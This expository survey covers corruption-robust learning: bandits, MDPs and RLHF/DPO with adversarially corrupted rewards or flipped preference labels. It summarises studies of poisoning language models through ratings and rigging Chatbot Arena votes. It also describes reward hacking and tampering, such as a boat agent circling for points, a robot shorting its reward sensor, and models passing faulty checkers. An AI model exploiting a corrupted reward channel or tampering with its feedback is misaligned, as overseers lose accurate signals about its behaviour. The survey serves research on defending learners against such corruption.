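# Learning guarantees under adversarially corrupted rewards and preference labels

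## Rewards, preference labels and what it means to corrupt them

Many machine learning systems learn from feedback. Some receive a reward after each action, which is a number that might record a click or a sale. Others receive preference labels, which record which of two answers a person judged better. Anyone who can alter this feedback can steer what the system learns. The theory of corruption-robust learning is about how much damage such a person can do and which algorithms limit it.

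Online advertising is a standard example. A platform picks an ad for each page view, earns money when the visitor clicks, and learns from the clicks which ads people like. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes a fraud in which a bot keeps making searches that trigger a certain ad and never clicks on it, which makes the ad look unpopular and benefits its competitor. Fake restaurant reviews mislead a recommendation system in the same way.

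Chatbots that learn from users' ratings have a similar weakness. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on 10,000 ordinary ratings and 100 that rewarded false financial news. In multiple-choice tests, the model then picked the false statement 73% of the time, compared with 34% when the training data contained no bad ratings. The attack worked less well on open questions about the fake news or an invented animal. The model kept to its old answers even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were bad, and it gave the false answer only 16% of the time when 5,000 of 10,000 were bad. Public rankings of chatbots also depend on crowd votes. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in simulation that adding hundreds of rigged votes to about 1.7 million real ones could raise a chosen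 model's rank.

Most of the feedback in these examples is honest, but some is corrupted. To say precisely how much worse a learner must do as a result, we need a model of its task, a limit on the adversary, and a measure of loss. Throughout, the *clean reward* is the one the learner should be judged on, and the *observed reward* is the one it receives, which may have been altered.

### Learning from rewards

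The simplest model is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. In each of T rounds a learner picks one of K actions, or arms, and sees a reward for that arm only. Each arm has an average reward that the learner does not know. Suppose a platform can show one of two ads, and visitors click on ad A 5% of the time and on ad B 3% of the time. The platform has to show both many times to find out which is better, and each time it shows B, it gets 0.02 fewer clicks on average than if it had shown A.

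Regret adds up these losses. It is the total clean reward lost compared with always acting optimally: if μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μ(t) that of the arm chosen in round t, the regret is the sum of μ* − μ(t) over all rounds. A platform that shows ad B in 1,000 of 10,000 page views has a regret of 20 clicks. (Some authors use the rewards actually drawn in place of the averages, which adds an element of chance.)

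Regret bounds describe how regret grows with the number of rounds T, ignoring constant factors. For large T, regret of O(√T) is at most some constant times √T, and regret of Ω(√T) is at least some positive constant times √T. The symbol Õ is like O but also hides logarithmic factors, such as log T. A learner that never improves has linear regret, meaning regret proportional to T, whereas if regret is of order √T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Some bounds have the form Õ(√T + C), where C measures the corruption. Over a million rounds √T is 1,000, so corruption well below 1,000 changes such a bound little, while corruption of 100,000 dominates it.

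Unlike a bandit, a Markov decision process (MDP) lets the learner's current choice affect its later options. The learner is always in some state, and its action determines both the reward and the probability of moving to each next state. For example, a warehouse robot's state might be its position, and it might receive a reward only when it delivers a parcel. Its first few moves earn no reward but still matter because they affect where it ends up. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and its value is the total reward it earns on average over the task.

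Corruption can depend on the state. Suppose a faulty scanner by one doorway registers a delivery whenever the robot rolls past. The robot would maximize its observed reward by going back and forth through that doorway. A *corrupt reward MDP* (CRMDP) models this kind of fault with a fixed function f, unknown to the learner, that turns each state's clean reward into the observed one.

### Learning from comparisons

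People find it hard to put a number on the quality of an answer and easier to say which of two they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model links the two kinds of judgement. It assumes that each option has a hidden reward r and that a person prefers option a to option b with probability

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

An answer is preferred with probability 50% when the two rewards are equal, about 73% when its reward is higher by 1, and about 88% when it is higher by 2. This probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change it. Under this model, the better answer loses some comparisons even without an adversary.

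Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this to language models. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) describes a process in which developers start with a model that already answers reasonably well, called the reference policy. Labelers compare pairs of its answers, such as two summaries of the same article. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the labelers' choices. Finally, the developers train the language model to earn a high predicted reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. A wrong label therefore harms the policy indirectly, by distorting the reward model used to train it.

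Direct preference optimization (DPO) computes rewards from the policy instead of training a separate reward model. The reward of an answer is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained policy and its probability under the reference policy, where β controls how far the trained policy may drift from the reference. Training maximizes the probability of the observed labels under the Bradley-Terry model. With β = 1, a policy that has doubled the probability of one of two summaries and halved that of the other implies a reward difference of log 4, which corresponds to an 80% chance that a labeler prefers the first. If someone swaps the label, the training step pushes the two probabilities in the opposite directions.

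### How much an adversary may change

No learner can succeed if the corruption is unlimited and leaves no trace in the data, as proved in the next section. Every positive result therefore assumes some limit on the corruption, and five such limits are common.

| Limit | What the adversary may do | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption budget C | Change the rewards by at most C in total over T rounds | Bandits and MDPs |
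| Number of flipped labels, also written C | Reverse at most C comparisons | Learning online from comparisons |
| Corruption fraction ε | Alter at most a share ε of the records | Fixed datasets |
| Number of corrupt states | Falsify the reward in that many states | CRMDPs |
| Fraction of labelers | Control everything that this share of labelers report | Crowds |

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a corruption budget of 1,000 allows 1,000 changes from 0 to 1, or 10,000 changes of 0.1. A preference label can only be flipped or left unchanged, so summing the corruption is equivalent to counting the corrupted rounds, as Di, He and Gu (2024) point out in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*.

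Multiplying the corrupted fraction by the number of labels gives the count C, so corrupting 1% of 100,000 labels means C = 1,000. However, definitions based on a fraction often allow more than label flips. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker inspect the whole dataset and then rewrite the recorded behavior in a pair as well as its preference label. Work on corruption budgets usually considers a C that is small relative to T. If an adversary corrupts a constant 1% of all rounds, C is 0.01T, and a regret bound that contains C is linear in T.

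The number of corrupt labelers or states is harder to convert into an amount of corruption. Ten bad labelers in a crowd of 1,000 account for 1% of the labels if everybody labels equally often, but close to 10% if each of the ten labels ten times as often as the average. A method that relies on the labelers alone can give no guarantee once half of them are adversarial. A single corrupt state may account for almost none or nearly all of the corruption, depending on how often the learner visits it, and a learner attracted by its false rewards will visit it often.

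### What the adversary sees and what the learner knows

The timing of the corruption matters as well as the amount. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) states the distinction that most of the recent literature uses. A *weak adversary* chooses how to corrupt the reward of every action before the learner draws one, while a *strong adversary* chooses its corruption after seeing the action and the reward. The terms vary between papers. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) calls the weak adversary "medium" and uses "weak" for an adversary that does not react to the learner at all.

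Wang and colleagues use an adversary trying to hide the best arm to show why it matters whether the adversary acts before or after seeing the learner's choice. A strong adversary acts after, so it lowers the reward only in rounds when the learner pulls that arm. Once the learner's estimate of the arm is low, it seldom pulls the arm, and the adversary has to make few further changes. A weak adversary acts before and can't tell when the pull will come, so it has to lower the arm's reward in every round. If a platform shows its best ad 500 times in a million page views, the strong adversary makes at most 500 changes and the weak one makes a million. Theorists therefore measure a weak adversary's corruption by the largest change it makes to any arm in each round, and a strong adversary's only by the change to the arm that the learner pulled.

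A learner can defend against a weak adversary by choosing actions at random, because the adversary may know each action's probability but not which action is drawn. This defense fails against a strong adversary, and regret can then grow with the number of actions or features, as a later section explains.

The learner may or may not know C. If it does, it can allow for the worst case. Suppose C is 50 and the platform has shown each of two ads 1,000 times. Corruption can then have changed the difference between their average rewards by at most 50/1,000 = 0.05, so even ignoring random variation, the platform should not drop an ad that trails by less than that. A learner that does not know C has to handle every level of corruption at once, and its guarantee depends on how much actually occurred. Knowing C is a strong assumption in practice, because someone committing fraud is unlikely to disclose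 the amount.

### Random flips and chosen flips

Labels go wrong even without an adversary, because people misread, click the wrong button or stop paying attention. Random errors like these are far easier to deal with than the same number of errors chosen by an adversary, and a short calculation shows why.

Let p be the probability that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B, and suppose each label then flips with probability ε, regardless of its content. The observed probability of a vote for A is

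(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

So A's lead over one half is multiplied by 1 − 2ε and keeps its sign as long as ε is below one half. With p = 0.7 and ε = 0.2, A is still preferred in 62% of the observed labels. A learner that knows ε can undo the shrinkage by dividing by 1 − 2ε. Chowdhury and colleagues apply this correction to the DPO loss, so that on average the corrected loss on noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on clean ones.

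The correction requires more labels. In their bound, a flip rate of ε multiplies the trained policy's error by 1/(1 − 2ε). Since the error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, keeping it fixed takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, or about 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. At 50%, the labels carry no information.

An adversary who chooses which labels to flip can do more damage than the same number of random flips. If 70 of 100 labels favor A and 30 favor B, twenty random flips would hit about 14 of the labels for A and 6 of those for B, leaving A ahead by 62 to 38. An adversary who flips twenty labels for A produces a tie, and one more flip makes B the winner. The number of adversarial flips A can withstand therefore depends on its lead over one half, here 20 points, and very few are needed to reverse a close comparison.

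In a larger dataset, the adversary can also choose which pairs to corrupt. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of answers with 100 labels each, and the labels for every pair split 70 to 30. A corruption fraction of 1% allows 1,000 flips. Random flips would lower the favorite's average count from 70 votes to 69.6. An adversary who makes 21 flips in each targeted pair can reverse the majority in 47 pairs and leave the other labels almost untouched. Correcting for a single flip rate can't fix this, because the rate is zero on most pairs and 21% on a few.

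Errors that aren't malicious can also have this effect. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, simulated labels with flip rates from 10% to 40% and measured the angle between the direction of preference that DPO learned and the true one. The angle averaged 0.383 with random flips and 0.591 when the flips were tied to a feature unrelated to the true preference. Correcting for an overall flip rate reduced the total error in both cases by fixing the strength of the learned preferences, but it left the angles almost unchanged, at 0.383 and 0.592.

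### Regret on clean and on observed rewards

A definition of regret must also specify which rewards to count. Lykouris and colleagues counted the observed ones, so in their model the learner earns the corrupted reward. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, argued that this is the wrong measure for click fraud and fake reviews, where it doesn't matter how well a system pleases the fraudsters.

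Regret on clean rewards differs from regret on observed rewards by at most 2C. If corruption changes each arm's reward by at most c in a given round, it changes the difference between any fixed arm's reward and the reward of the arm the learner pulled by at most 2c. Over all rounds, these changes add up to at most 2C. This holds for every fixed arm, so it also holds for the best one.

When C is small, a theorem about one measure is nearly as good as a theorem about the other. When C is large, regret can be low on one measure and high on the other. Gupta and colleagues consider two arms that always pay 0 and 1, and an adversary that swaps the two payments in a random half of the rounds. The learner then sees each arm pay 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its regret on observed rewards is small, because neither arm does much better than the other. On clean rewards it loses about half a unit per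 round, which matches the average corruption per round, and no algorithm can avoid a loss of that order. From here on, regret means regret on clean rewards unless otherwise stated.

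## Why no learner can overcome unlimited, undetectable corruption

A learner can often cope with false rewards if true ones outnumber them. But if the corruption is unlimited, the same observed rewards can support opposite conclusions about what the learner should do. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved this for Markov decision processes using little more than subtraction.

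### The corrupt reward MDP

The proof concerns corrupt reward MDPs (CRMDPs), in which a fixed function f(s, x) turns the clean reward x of a state s into the observed reward. There are finitely many states and actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The learner does not know the clean rewards or f. It knows only a class of CRMDPs that includes the one it is in. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret across that class.

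In one of the paper's examples, an agent trained on a boat-racing game found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned it a high score while it lost every race. If the designers wanted it to win races, the clean reward in the lagoon is 0 and f raises it. In a hypothetical example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. The function f turns any clean reward into 1 in the shower and leaves rewards elsewhere unchanged.

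The model describes only the relation between clean and observed rewards, so it covers badly chosen scores, broken sensors and deliberate tampering. It therefore applies to the boat and the robot, even though nobody is attacking them. Random noise would average out over many visits, but the shower produces the same false reading every time.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

If the class contains every possible assignment of clean rewards and every possible corruption function, then the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have. A policy here can learn from everything observed so far and can choose at random, so the theorem applies to every learning algorithm.

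The proof pairs each world with a mirrored one. If a state s has clean reward r(s) in the original world, it has clean reward 1 − r(s) in the mirrored world. The corruption function changes from f to f⁻, where f⁻(s, x) = f(s, 1 − x). The observed reward in the mirrored world is then

f⁻(s, 1 − r(s)) = f(s, 1 − (1 − r(s))) = f(s, r(s)),

which is the observed reward in the original world. The class contains all functions, so it contains both worlds.

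For example, suppose the robot can choose at each step to be in the kitchen or the shower. In the original world, both sensor readings are correct.

| Place | Observed reward in both worlds | Clean reward, original world | Clean reward, mirrored world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Shower | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A robot that spends 60 of 100 steps in the shower earns 62 in the original world and 38 in the mirrored one. It could have earned at most 90 in the original world, by always showering, and 80 in the mirrored one, by never showering. Its regret is 28 in the original world and 42 in the mirrored one, or 70 in total. Spending more steps in the shower lowers the regret in the original world and raises it by the same amount in the mirrored one. The total stays at 70, so every robot has a regret of at least 35 in at least one of the two worlds.

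The general proof follows the same steps. Let G be the clean reward that a policy earns on average over t steps in the original world. Because the observations match, the policy behaves the same way in both worlds and visits each state equally often. Each step that earns r(s) in the original world earns 1 − r(s) in the mirrored one, so the policy earns t − G there. Let M be the most that any policy can earn in the original world and m the least. The policy that earns m in the original world earns t − m in the mirrored one, which is the most anyone can earn there. The policy's regret is then

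- M − G in the original world, and
- (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirrored world.

The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the policy does, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst policy in the original world. Choosing the original world to make M − m as large as possible proves the theorem.

If the clean rewards are 0 in one place and 1 in the other, M − m is 100 over 100 steps. A robot that ignores its sensor and chooses a place by coin toss at each step has an expected regret of 50 in both worlds. No learner can guarantee less, so using the observed rewards does not improve the worst-case guarantee.

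### Why more data does not help

Corruption is undetectable here when two worlds with different clean rewards give the same probability to every sequence of observations, whatever the learner does. A million more visits to the shower would give the robot a more precise estimate of the observed reward, but that reward is the same in both worlds. Even if the robot knew it was in one of the two worlds in the table, it could not find out which.

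The same limit applies to training. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) shows, in a theorem written for the proof checker Lean, that if a supervisor's feedback is identical in two situations, the learning algorithm makes the same update in both.

Information from outside the reward channel can show which world the learner is in. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, designed a game in which one of two buttons awards a point each round and a scorekeeper reports the results. After four rounds, the reports reverse. Either the buttons have swapped or the scorekeeper has begun reporting the opposite of every result, and further reports cannot show which. One independent record of whether a button awarded a point after the reversal is enough to tell, because in this game a scorekeeper who starts lying never stops.

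Nik Khah gave language models such a record and asked for a one-letter verdict. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, caught every lying scorekeeper but also called an honest one a liar 38% of the time when nothing had changed. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so this error rate is weak evidence of how current models that reason first would perform. The result does show that a learner can misuse decisive evidence.

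A learner's task is much easier when two worlds produce even slightly different observations. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 0.6 in one world and 0.4 in the other, but only on 5% of questions. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) gives a lower bound on the learner's loss that shrinks exponentially with the number of labels. In this example, the bound falls by a factor of almost 60 over 1,000 labels.

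Gaikwad's own pair of worlds, however, is a case of undetectable corruption. On the affected questions, labelers favor the better answer with probability 0.6 in one world and 0.4 in the other, but the better answer also switches between the worlds. With two possible answers, these changes cancel, so if A is better in the first world, labelers choose A 60% of the time in both. The lower bound remains true but is far too weak, and the majority vote Gaikwad proposes for telling the worlds apart cannot work.

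### Two corrupt states are enough

The No Free Lunch theorem relies on allowing every possible corruption function. Everitt and colleagues call the result "not surprising", because observed rewards then have no connection to clean ones. In the mirrored world above, for example, the readings in both the kitchen and the shower are false. Most real sensors work most of the time, so a learner might still succeed if only a few states are corrupt.

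Their Theorem 16 shows that two standard kinds of learner can still fail badly in an environment that is easy in several respects. Every state is either safe or risky. Safe states are never corrupt, and only a limited number of risky states can be. The learner can reach every state and stay there as long as it likes. High rewards are also common: for any number δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the risky states have a clean reward below δ. For example, at least half of the risky states have a clean reward of 0.5 or more.

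Here is a version with five risky states, two of them corrupt.

| State | Observed reward | Clean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 |

A learner that maximizes its observed reward explores all five states, settles in state 5 and earns 0.2 per step. Someone who knew the clean rewards would stay in state 1 and earn 1 per step. The learner's average regret is therefore 0.8 per step in the long run. With n risky states and rewards spaced evenly from 1/n to 1, this regret is 1 − 1/n, or 0.99 for 100 states.

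Corrupting state 5 alone would do almost as much damage, but then states 1 and 5 would both have a clean reward of 0.2. That would put 40% of the states below 0.3 and break the condition that high rewards are common. Corrupting state 1 as well keeps the environment easy.

The other learner in the theorem seems better prepared. It is a Bayesian agent that starts with a probability for every possible combination of clean rewards and corruption, updates these probabilities as it observes rewards, and maximizes the clean reward it expects. It treats the observed reward as evidence and has no wish to collect false rewards. Suppose it finds a reading of 1 suspicious and settles in state 4, which shows 0.8. There is another world in the class with exactly the same observations, in which state 5 is honest, state 4 has a clean reward of 0.2 and state 1 has a clean reward of 1. The agent behaves the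 same way there and again loses 0.8 per step. Whichever state it prefers, the proof makes that state one of the worst and gives a clean reward of 1 to some other state. (If the agent prefers the state with the lowest observed reward, no corruption is necessary.)

This argument requires that in at least one world, once the agent has seen every state, one state has a strictly higher expected clean reward than all the others. Almost every prior meets this condition (the exceptions have measure zero), but some very uniform priors leave a tie, and the theorem does not cover them.

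The theorem also concerns the worst world in the class, while a Bayesian agent maximizes its average reward over all of them, weighted by its prior. If the prior is accurate and the bad world is very unlikely, the agent may be right to accept the risk. This defense is weaker against an adversary who knows the agent's preferences and can choose the world accordingly.

The next section covers some ways to avoid the impossibility result in Theorem 16. A learner can choose at random among many states with high observed rewards, or get information about a state while in a different one. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, a direct reply to the impossibility result, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) showed that a learner can identify corrupt states if their rewards differ sharply enough from those of nearby states.

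An inaccurate observed reward is harmless if no change of policy raises the observed total while lowering the clean one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a theorem by Skalse and colleagues that largely rules out such rewards when the learner can adjust its action probabilities freely. The only harmless observed rewards are then those that rank all policies exactly as the clean reward does, apart from trivial cases in which one of the rewards makes every policy equally good. This is because a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state, and two such sums with genuinely different weights will disagree about some small change in the visits. But if the learner must choose from a finite list of policies, harmless inaccurate rewards usually exist.

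### Why a few corrupt states are not a small budget

Two corrupt states out of 100 sounds like very little corruption. Converted into a corruption budget, it can be nearly the maximum.

If a state's observed reward is too high by d, each visit adds d to the budget C. In the 100-state version of the example above, the state that attracts the reward maximizer has an observed reward of 1 and a clean reward of 0.01. Once the learner settles there, each step adds 0.99 to C, which comes to about 990,000 over a million steps. A regret bound of the form Õ(√T + C) is then uninformative, because regret over a million steps can't exceed a million anyway.

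This calculation uses the strong-adversary measure. Under the weak-adversary measure, the false state adds 0.99 per step even if the learner avoids it. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) uses similar arithmetic in a lower bound, where the adversary shifts rewards in every round by slightly less than half the gap Δ between two actions, for a total between 3ΔT/8 and ΔT/2 over T rounds.

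An adversary with a budget of 1,000 can corrupt about 1,010 readings by 0.99 each. After that, the state returns its clean reward of 0.01, and a learner still visiting it will see the drop. Learners with a budget guarantee benefit because the corruption runs out, although in the worst case they must still lose an amount of order C, the corruption budget. The corruption in a CRMDP never runs out, so the positive results for small budgets in later sections do not conflict with Theorem 16.

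### Inferring what people want from what they do

In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes a person's behavior and infers which rewards the person is pursuing, instead of receiving rewards directly. Since people make mistakes, their behavior doesn't always reflect what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behavior and contains all the person's biases and errors. They show that any behavior is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. Someone who buys lottery tickets every week may enjoy them and plan well, or may hate them and plan so badly that they always do the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann treat the behavior as a corrupted version of optimal behavior and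 apply the bound from Everitt and colleagues to conclude that, without assumptions about the planner, any policy for serving this person may have at least half the largest possible regret.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that favoring simple explanations, a common answer to No Free Lunch theorems, does not help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in any plausible explanation describes a person who wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what they want. The behavior stays the same, and the program needs only a short extra instruction. Other simple explanations are ones nobody would accept, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way.

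They also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than these odd ones, because human biases take so much detail to describe. This claim is less secure, since any program that reproduces a person's behavior has to be long, and the shortest one might contain something like the person's goals and biases. The argument about reversing both parts does not depend on the conjecture.

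Choosing between an explanation and its reverse therefore requires a normative assumption, for example that people tend to pursue what they want. Such an assumption may be reasonable, but it can't come from the observed behavior. Similarly, the robot will pick the original world over the mirrored one if it assumes that a working sensor is more likely than one that reverses every reward, but that assumption has to come from knowledge about sensors.

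In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) show that what an observer can learn from someone who is still discovering what they like depends on what it assumes about them. Suppose the observer is watching a viewer try out film genres. If it assumes only that the viewer's average regret falls to zero, it can learn to recommend the best genre with low regret. It cannot learn how much the viewer likes the other genres, and any method's total error can grow in proportion to time, because a viewer who quickly settles on thrillers reveals almost nothing about how far behind comedies are. The observer can recover the rewards themselves under the stronger assumption that the viewer picks each genre with a probability that depends on its estimated reward in a known way, and that these estimates converge to the truth.

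Assuming random errors is not enough to guarantee learning if their rate is unknown. Suppose a demonstrator takes one action 80% of the time. The demonstrator could be a perfect expert with an error rate of 20%, or an imperfect one who intends that action 89% of the time and has an error rate of 10%. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) uses pairs like this to show that, without further assumptions, a learner may be unable to tell a good expert from a much worse one.

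### Automatic checkers that accept wrong answers

Developers often train language models on mathematics and programming with an automatic checker that gives a reward of 1 to any answer that passes. A program may pass all the available tests and still fail on other inputs. Its observed reward is then 1, but its clean reward is 0.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, apply the argument from indistinguishable worlds to this kind of training. The full training record, including prompts, answers, verdicts and the model's parameters, has the same distribution whether every accepted answer is correct or some are wrong, so a monitor that uses only the record will raise the alarm equally often in both cases. Knowing that errors exist does not reveal which answers are wrong. No adjustment based on the record alone can be guaranteed to make accepted errors rarer without also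 making correct answers rarer, because correct and incorrect answers trade places between two indistinguishable worlds.

These proofs are as permissive as the original No Free Lunch theorem because they allow any accepted answer to be wrong. In practice, a mathematician reading the record could spot many errors by using knowledge about correctness that the verdicts do not contain. The theorems show that some such knowledge is necessary.

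Moya and colleagues also trained a model with half a billion parameters to replace digits in a sequence. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers during training, and using the results to steer the model away from errors, raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%. The task is artificial and the audits were always right, but the result shows that a moderate amount of independent information can be enough to counter a faulty checker.

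### What remains when only a fraction is corrupt

Even when corruption is limited, a learner cannot tell some worlds apart, but the clean rewards in those worlds can't differ as much. Suppose a learner has only one state and one action, and 1% of its observed rewards are 10 while the rest are 0. In one world, the clean reward is always 0, and an adversary who controls 1% of the records inserted every 10. In another, the clean reward is 10 in 1% of cases, and the adversary's records follow the same distribution as the clean ones. The average clean reward is 0 in the first world and 0.1 in the second, but no amount of data can show the learner which world it is in.

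The difference of 0.1 is the square root of the corruption fraction, 0.01. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) uses a pair of one-state worlds to prove that an error of order √ε is unavoidable when an adversary controls a fraction ε of the rewards. An error this large requires rare rewards far above the average, as in the example. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, replacing 1% of them can shift the average by at most 0.01.

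## Restrictions that make corrupted rewards learnable again

A learner can do well in a corrupt reward MDP if it can check one state's reward from another, or if true high rewards greatly outnumber false ones. Everitt and colleagues proved a guarantee for each case. Both guarantees assume, as Theorem 16 does, that safe states are never corrupt and that at most q of the risky states are. A safe state could be the laboratory where engineers have tested a robot's reward sensor.

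Everitt and colleagues rejected the perhaps more natural assumption that observed rewards are never far from clean ones, because their own examples, such as the boat circling in the lagoon, violate it.

### Checking one state's reward from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot can learn the reward in the shower only by standing there, where its sensor fails. With *decoupled feedback*, the learner receives a report in each state about the reward of a randomly chosen state, which may be a different one. Some reports may be blank, because not every state is observable from every other. Reports received in an uncorrupted state are all true, whichever state they describe, while those received in a corrupt state can be anything.

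Suppose a robot moves between a kitchen and a laundry room, each with a clean reward of 0 or 1, and knows that at most one of the rooms is corrupt.

| Feedback | Reports in the kitchen | Reports in the laundry room | Possible clean rewards (kitchen, laundry room) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Kitchen 0 | Laundry room 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | Kitchen 0, laundry room 1 | Kitchen 0, laundry room 1 | (0, 1) |

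With ordinary feedback, either reading could be false, so the robot can rule out only (1, 0), which would require two corrupt rooms. With decoupled feedback, it receives the same two reports in both rooms. If either report were false, both rooms would be corrupt, so both reports must be true. Two rooms are enough only because the reports agree. If they disagreed, the robot would know that one room was corrupt but not which, and it would need reports from a third room.

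Theorem 19 generalizes this example. Suppose at most q states are corrupt. A learner that can reach every state can learn every clean reward if it can observe each state's reward either from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states. A report from a safe state is true by assumption. Among 2q + 1 reports from different states, such as seven reports when q is three, at most q are false, so the majority are true.

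In the proof, the learner wanders at random until it has collected all the reports. If there are S states and A actions, and the best route between any two states takes at most D steps on average, the random walk takes at most 4D·A^(2D)·S³ steps on average. For a 5-by-5 grid with five actions and D = 8, that is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps. A real random walk would finish far sooner, but the theorem shows only that learning is possible and gives little information about its speed.

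A learner that knows the clean rewards faces an ordinary MDP, where a standard algorithm has regret of order √(t log t) over t steps, so its average regret per step falls to zero. Theorem 20 extends this to the Bayesian agent that failed in Theorem 16, which now has reports it can compare. That agent minimizes its average regret over all the worlds in its prior. If its regret grew in proportion to time in even one of them, this average would eventually exceed that of a learner that first explores and then runs the standard algorithm, contradicting the assumption that the agent minimizes it.

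### Which kinds of feedback qualify

Ordinary reinforcement learning never meets the condition when there is any corruption, because each state's reward can be observed only from that state, and 1 is greater than 2q only when q is zero.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the learner watches a person who knows the clean reward. If the person turns left at a junction, the learner finds out something about the places to the left and right, but little about places far away. The learner therefore gets evidence about each state's reward from only a few other states, often fewer than the condition requires.

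Learning from stories works better, because a learner can read about almost any situation from almost anywhere. Occasional careful evaluations by a human supervisor may work better still. If the robot receives them in the laboratory, it can learn the reward of every other state from that one safe state. Everitt and colleagues conclude that stories and evaluations can solve the problem of corrupted rewards under fairly realistic assumptions, while ordinary and inverse reinforcement learning probably cannot.

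This ranking applies to sensory corruption, where reports are corrupted on their way to the learner. If all the stories share a prejudice, or the supervisor misjudges a situation, the reports are false wherever the learner receives them, so a majority vote also gives the wrong answer.

Some researchers had argued that an inverse learner is immune to corruption because it treats what it sees as evidence and gains nothing by falsifying it. Everitt and colleagues give a counterexample, which we can picture as a robot that accompanies its owner between a garden and a living room. The robot can go to either place or let the owner decide. When it lets the owner decide in the living room, its camera always shows the owner trying to stay, but they end up in the garden half the time. There are two explanations:

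- The owner wants to stay, but the attempt fails half the time.
- The owner wants to go to the garden and succeeds half the time, and the camera misreads the gesture.

Both explanations predict the same observations. The owner's actions in the garden don't affect where the two go next, so the robot can't infer from them which place the owner prefers. If the robot considers a working camera more likely than a broken one, it will keep the owner in the living room forever, which is the worst possible policy if the second explanation is true. The example fails the condition of Theorem 19 because all the evidence comes from one risky state.

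A learner also has to act on the extra information. In the scorekeeper game described earlier, Nik Khah added two new buttons after the reports had reversed and asked language models which one gave a reward. In games where the two Qwen models had correctly called the scorekeeper a liar in a separate prompt, they still chose the scorekeeper's favored button more than 80% of the time. The models again had to answer without reasoning first.

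### Scoring an action the learner didn't take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adapted decoupling to neural networks. A supervisor gives each action an approval score that already reflects its long-term consequences, so the learner only has to find the action with the highest score in each state. At every step, the learner draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks for the score of the other.

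Suppose a robot can tidy up, which deserves a score of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score the robot receives. If the robot is scored on the action it takes, it receives 10 for pressing the button and 1 for tidying. With decoupled approval, the robot instead asks for a score on an action chosen independently of the one it takes. The button then raises the average score of both actions equally, so tidying stays ahead by 1.

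The proof assumes that corruption adds an amount c to the score, where c may depend on the state the robot reaches but not on the action k it asked about. The policy-gradient version of the method changes the policy in proportion to the score times ∇log π(k | s), the direction that makes action k more likely in state s. Because k is independent of the action the robot takes, corruption adds the average of c times the average of ∇log π(k | s) to the expected update. The second average is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to one, so corruption doesn't change the expected update.

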